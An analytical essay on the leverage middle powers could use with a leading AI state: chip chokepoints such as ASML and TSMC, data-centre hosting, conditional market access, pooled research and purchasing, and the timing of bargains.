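In Adopt for Advantage, cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones and countries have time to learn to use them. A government would do best to get AI into its hospitals, companies and offices, and has little reason to pay for a frontier model. Cheap models are also good in Transform or Die, but the economy changes so fast that a country must retrain workers and reorganise whole industries before foreign competitors overtake them. In Tiered Access, the best systems are well ahead and the leader decides who may use them, so other countries' main task is to negotiate a place in a high tier.

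Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. The Carnegie paper advises some middle powers to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or some other point of interdependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. According to the paper, such positions are valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most.

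AI progress is fast in late 2026, but the advantage of having the leading AI is probably small for translation and still large for finding software flaws. The speed of progress and the size of this advantage are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power would be fast and would favour whoever had the most chips.

Countries that follow the advice to find a chokepoint may have only temporary bargaining power over a leader that gains a DSA. As the world moves further into Chokepoint World, the leader needs more chips and a supplier's position becomes more valuable. But if the leader then automates its industry, that position could lose nearly all its value within a few years.

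### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint because ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, which the best AI chips need. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt still consider it irreplaceable in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026).

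A Dutch ban on new machines would work slowly, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have. Refusing to repair those machines would disrupt production sooner. Without South Korean memory, American companies would probably run short of new AI chips within months, although the American company Micron also makes this memory and could supply part of what they needed.

Countries can win concessions by restricting exports that others depend on. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, and some foreign car factories had to stop production. That autumn the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export-control rule, and in return China paused its latest restrictions for a year. But restricting exports, or even threatening to, gives customers a reason to find another supplier. By the time of the deal, the American government had bought a stake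 in a domestic rare-earth producer. Similarly, when Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies soon found other sources for much of their hydrogen fluoride, one of the three.

The leading state can also pressure its suppliers. After President Trump threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, TSMC said in March 2025 that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, which will move part of Taiwan's chokepoint to the United States. ASML depends on American components, and American pressure has helped keep its best machines out of China since 2019. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says the United States might respond to even a careful middle-power coalition with conditions on advanced chips, tariffs on semiconductors, or pressure through military alliances.

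For this reason Brookings advises middle powers to make mutual dependence more visible, to give both sides a reason for restraint, rather than use supply-chain positions as threats. The Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls export controls on ASML machines an appealing "desperation move", even though they might not serve Dutch or European economic interests. A quiet reminder is probably the better tactic for now, since American officials already know where the machines come from.

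ASML needed roughly two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a commercial product. If AI made that work ten times faster, the leading state could have a substitute in about two years and use its existing machines in the meantime. Countries that control a critical supply like this can therefore restrain a leading state that still depends on foreign factories, but they could do little to restrain one with automated industry.

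### Energy and sites for data centres

Countries with spare electricity can offer the leading AI state a place to run its chips. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe the United States as short of minerals and held back by an ageing grid. Kazakhstan has both minerals and cheap power. In 2026 it signed an agreement with Nvidia worth up to $10 billion for a "data centre valley", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أميركا والصين* (2026).

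A country that hosts the leading state's data centers can cut off their power or seize them, but this threat gives it less leverage when the leader can use other hosts instead. Suppose the leader needs 10 gigawatts of data center capacity abroad and five countries offer 3 gigawatts each. If one withdraws, the leader still has 12 gigawatts, which is enough. If two withdraw together, it has only 9. Hosts would therefore gain a lot of leverage by coordinating, but each has a reason to undercut the others while companies are choosing sites.

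Hosting a data centre doesn't give a country control of the models inside it. *The new non-alignment* (Atlantic Council, 2026) points out that the government with legal authority over an AI company has authority over its model wherever the model runs. Gulf countries also offer money, and their state funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. That is a large sum for a start-up but small compared with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026, according to Brookings.

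Data centres can also make their host country a target. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during Iran's war with the United States. A host may therefore need the leader's military protection, which weakens its bargaining position in any later dispute.

This leverage depends on how long the leader needs to build power stations at home. Local opposition and slow grid connections delay construction today, but a government that considered AI vital to national security could override much of the opposition. The host countries might then lose their leverage before anyone gained a decisive strategic advantage.

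### Market access in return for safety

Middle powers can also bargain with access to their customers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They also want these countries to agree on a common agenda before a summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS's summary of their argument, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

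The EU has the most experience with this approach. Many foreign companies applied its data-protection rules worldwide because it was cheaper to run one system than two. It is less clear that AI companies would do the same. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides of this dispute. A developer could sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk documents only for Europe, so European rules would change little elsewhere. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would be expensive.

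Few other countries have rules that could support a joint demand. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A coalition would have to write most of its entry conditions from scratch.

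The market would also shrink relative to the world economy. The EU produces about 17 percent of world output. If it grew by 2 percent a year in the earlier growth example, its share would be under 5 percent after ten years. A company whose profits were proportional to each region's share of world output would lose about a sixth of its profits by leaving the EU at the start, but less than a twentieth by leaving after ten years.

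Market access already has another weakness, because it affects only the models that companies want to sell abroad. A government that keeps its strongest model for its own military doesn't need to pass a European safety test. Conditional access could make commercial AI safer for everyone, but it would hardly limit how the leading state used AI against other countries.

### Pooled research and purchasing

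If a frontier model is too expensive for any one middle power, several could build one together. In an interview with Reed, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. The group could afford this but would have to spend the money unusually well. Leicht's plan would give the work to an independent company with a great deal of freedom. The governments would accept that the company might never make a profit, just as they don't expect a profit when they buy warplanes.

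ECFR's *Capability club* proposes a cheaper option, in which European countries, Canada, India, Japan and others would research new approaches to AI together and share their supercomputers. If today's methods reach their limits, a smaller group with a better idea might catch up. Even if they don't, members would at least have access to more computing power than each has alone.

Brookings favours focusing on industrial AI, where American companies are less established. Japan's Noetra project already has backing from 44 companies and organisations and is building models for robots and factories. South Korea could contribute memory chips, and Europe could contribute money and large industrial customers. China would be a formidable competitor, since it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends starting with power grids, hospitals and other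 systems in which governments may refuse Chinese equipment at any price.

Joint purchasing may be easier than joint research. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1 percent of that to products from the coalition would create €20 billion of orders a year, twice the maximum public funding in the EU's tender for giant AI data centres. Companies could borrow against those orders. Airbus, which had firm launch orders and a single company responsible for delivery, became a serious competitor to Boeing. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with many members and little money, spent years on standards without producing a competitor to the American cloud companies.

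Brookings suggests giving countries access in proportion to what they contribute, and requiring a supermajority for major spending decisions, to stop members from taking the benefits and leaving. The coalition would still depend on American chips at first. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, so the United States could delay Noetra by withholding them. Stockpiling chips and buying from several suppliers would help.

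Supply-chain chokepoints give other countries leverage because the leader needs what they export. These countries could also pool resources to build a joint AI model, which would make them less dependent on the leader. A good joint model would remain useful even after the leader had built substitutes for everything it used to import. It would not stop a state that was willing to use force, and if the project came close to the frontier, it could become a target for sabotage before it was finished.

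### Switching to the other great power

A country can also threaten to take its business to the leader's rival. This worked for Egypt in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union financed the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan could get better terms from Washington if they jointly built enough capability to credibly threaten a switch to open models or other chip designs.

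Kazakhstan is trying to work with both the United States and China. In June 2026 its AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The US State Department has since said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take part in initiatives that promote a rival vision of AI, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Malaysia has already had to choose, leaving a China-backed project with Huawei equipment in 2025 under American pressure during trade talks, as guywj notes in *The Long Peace That Isn’t*.

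The strength of a country's threat to switch AI suppliers depends on how good the alternative is. China can offer strong open models cheaply, but it is short of advanced chips at home and could not easily equip many other countries. Chatham House, a British think tank, sees deliberate alignment with either the United States or China as the most coherent path for many middle powers. An aligned country may get better access, but it gives up most of its ability to threaten to leave.

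Forethought proposes a bargain built on this rivalry. The United States may need help from allies to beat China, so allies should offer that help and insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return. This is a reasonable offer while the outcome is uncertain. But if the allies' help is decisive, they lose their main source of leverage once China is defeated. They would do better to make their help conditional on receiving something before then. Switching sides is also useless if the two great powers agree on how to treat everyone else.

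### The sceptics

Gideon Rachman writes in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Existing dependence weakens the bargaining position of even a country with a good chokepoint. Suppose Japan threatened to withhold chipmaking materials from the United States, and the United States replied by threatening to withdraw military protection. If losing that protection would hurt Japan three times as much as losing the materials would hurt the United States, Japan would probably give in, however hard its materials were to replace.

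Drezner, in *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, quotes the argument that many middle powers did well because they could rely on American protection and trade with rival states without choosing between them, and that both conditions are disappearing. Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, answers that the United States and China also depend on supply chains that neither fully controls. Marks is right about the present, but the argument holds only while the great powers remain dependent, and automated industry might end that dependence.

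Leicht's Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* is more critical of how middle powers have responded. It argues that their drive for AI sovereignty is a mistaken reflex that leaves them on the margins of the AI economy. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but get few of its gains, and a second-rate national model does little to change that. Leicht would rather they used AI well, built leverage and negotiated access. He also thinks they should stop trying to restrain foreign developers through domestic law and instead regulate how people use AI at home.

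The economist Caffarra (2026) opposes this strategy in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, arguing that if Europe builds its industrial AI on American frontier models, it will only become more dependent on the companies that own them. Leicht's approach probably gives a country more useful AI in the next few years, but Caffarra's warning becomes more important as the lead grows, because switching models is expensive once a factory has been reorganised around a foreign one.

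In *The Moonshot*, written just after the American cut-off of June 2026, Leicht (2026) concedes that no interdependence or economic incentive truly binds the current US administration, which had not seriously considered the effects on allies. Leverage deters only a government that considers the consequences beforehand. Leicht therefore concludes that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States is this unreliable, a country that wants sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, whatever it costs.

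### When to bargain

A country's bargaining power may rise before it falls. Suppose the leader would lose 10 a year without a product the country supplies, and would need eight years to develop a substitute. The supplier could then demand up to 80. As the leader builds more data centres, its yearly loss rises to 20 while the replacement time falls to five years, so the supplier could demand 100. If AI then cuts the replacement time to one year and the yearly loss is 30, the supplier could demand only 30. Compared with bargaining at the start, the supplier could gain 20 by waiting if it judged the peak correctly but lose 50 if it waited too long, so waiting is a poor bet when progress is fast and hard to predict.

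Signing early doesn't solve the whole problem, because the leader can break the agreement later. Suppose the leader promises the supplier ten years of access, which costs the leader 10 a year. The loss the supplier could inflict if the leader cheated is 50 in the first year and halves every year, falling to 12.5 in the third year and about 6 in the fourth. A purely self-interested leader would therefore honour the agreement for three years, and the supplier would receive 30 of the 100 it expected. The supplier would do better to ask for 40 in the first year and 20 in the second, which the leader would still rather pay than lose the supply.

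Early agreements should therefore deliver most of their value quickly and in a form that the recipient can keep. Promises about the distant future are worth adding, since some leaders will keep them, but a country shouldn't give up much to get them. It should also hand over its own contribution in stages. For example, ASML could deliver machines in yearly batches, and a host country could approve new data centres one at a time.

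Most middle-power projects are slow by comparison. Noetra aims to have a general model around 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. The EU doesn't expect its first giant AI data centres to open until about mid-2028. If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues, the leader's need for foreign suppliers could change greatly before these projects are finished, so governments would have to use the chokepoints they have now as leverage.

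The leader may also feel rushed. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. If cheap models keep catching up, the United States will have less to offer in a few years, which gives it a reason to make generous long-term deals now. Neither side knows whose position will weaken first, and that uncertainty may be the best basis for an agreement both would accept.

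### What the poorest countries could rely on

The poorest countries have little to withhold. According to World Bank figures cited in Sky News Arabia's *خرائط القوة الجديدة* (2026), low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's shared commercial data-centre capacity, and only 27 percent of their people were online in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* points out that the least developed countries lack the functioning economies and bureaucracies that middle powers can use to adapt to AI.

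A few of these countries have important minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, and after it suspended exports in February 2025, the price more than doubled within a year. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and car makers can buy batteries without it. Chinese companies also own many of the mines. A country in this position can raise its income for a while, but it could not stop a leading state from building AI.

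Open models are a protection available to more countries. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that second-tier states can still get nearly the best AI mainly because open models catch up with the leading ones within months. Poorer countries can use open models without bargaining with anyone, as long as they have electricity and some computers. These countries would be the first to suffer if developers learned to prevent copying or stopped releasing their models.

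Weaker countries could also join stronger countries' agreements. Trade treaties often contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which gives every member the best terms that any member gets. An AI agreement with such a clause would entitle Malawi to the same model prices as Japan. This would cost the leader little, since poor countries buy little AI. Middle powers might support the clause in return for votes in international bodies, or to offer the Global South an alternative to American and Chinese systems, as the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) and others want them to. The clause would protect Malawi only while Japan could get the leader to honour the agreement.

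A dominant state may continue some help to other countries because it needs their cooperation for its own safety. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other countries needed the samples to prepare for a pandemic. In 2011 the World Health Organization's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers reserve part of their pandemic vaccine production for the organization to distribute. A dominant state would still want early warning of new diseases, and perhaps of AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. To get that warning, it might pay for clinics and secure computer networks in poor countries, at least until it could monitor those countries without their help.
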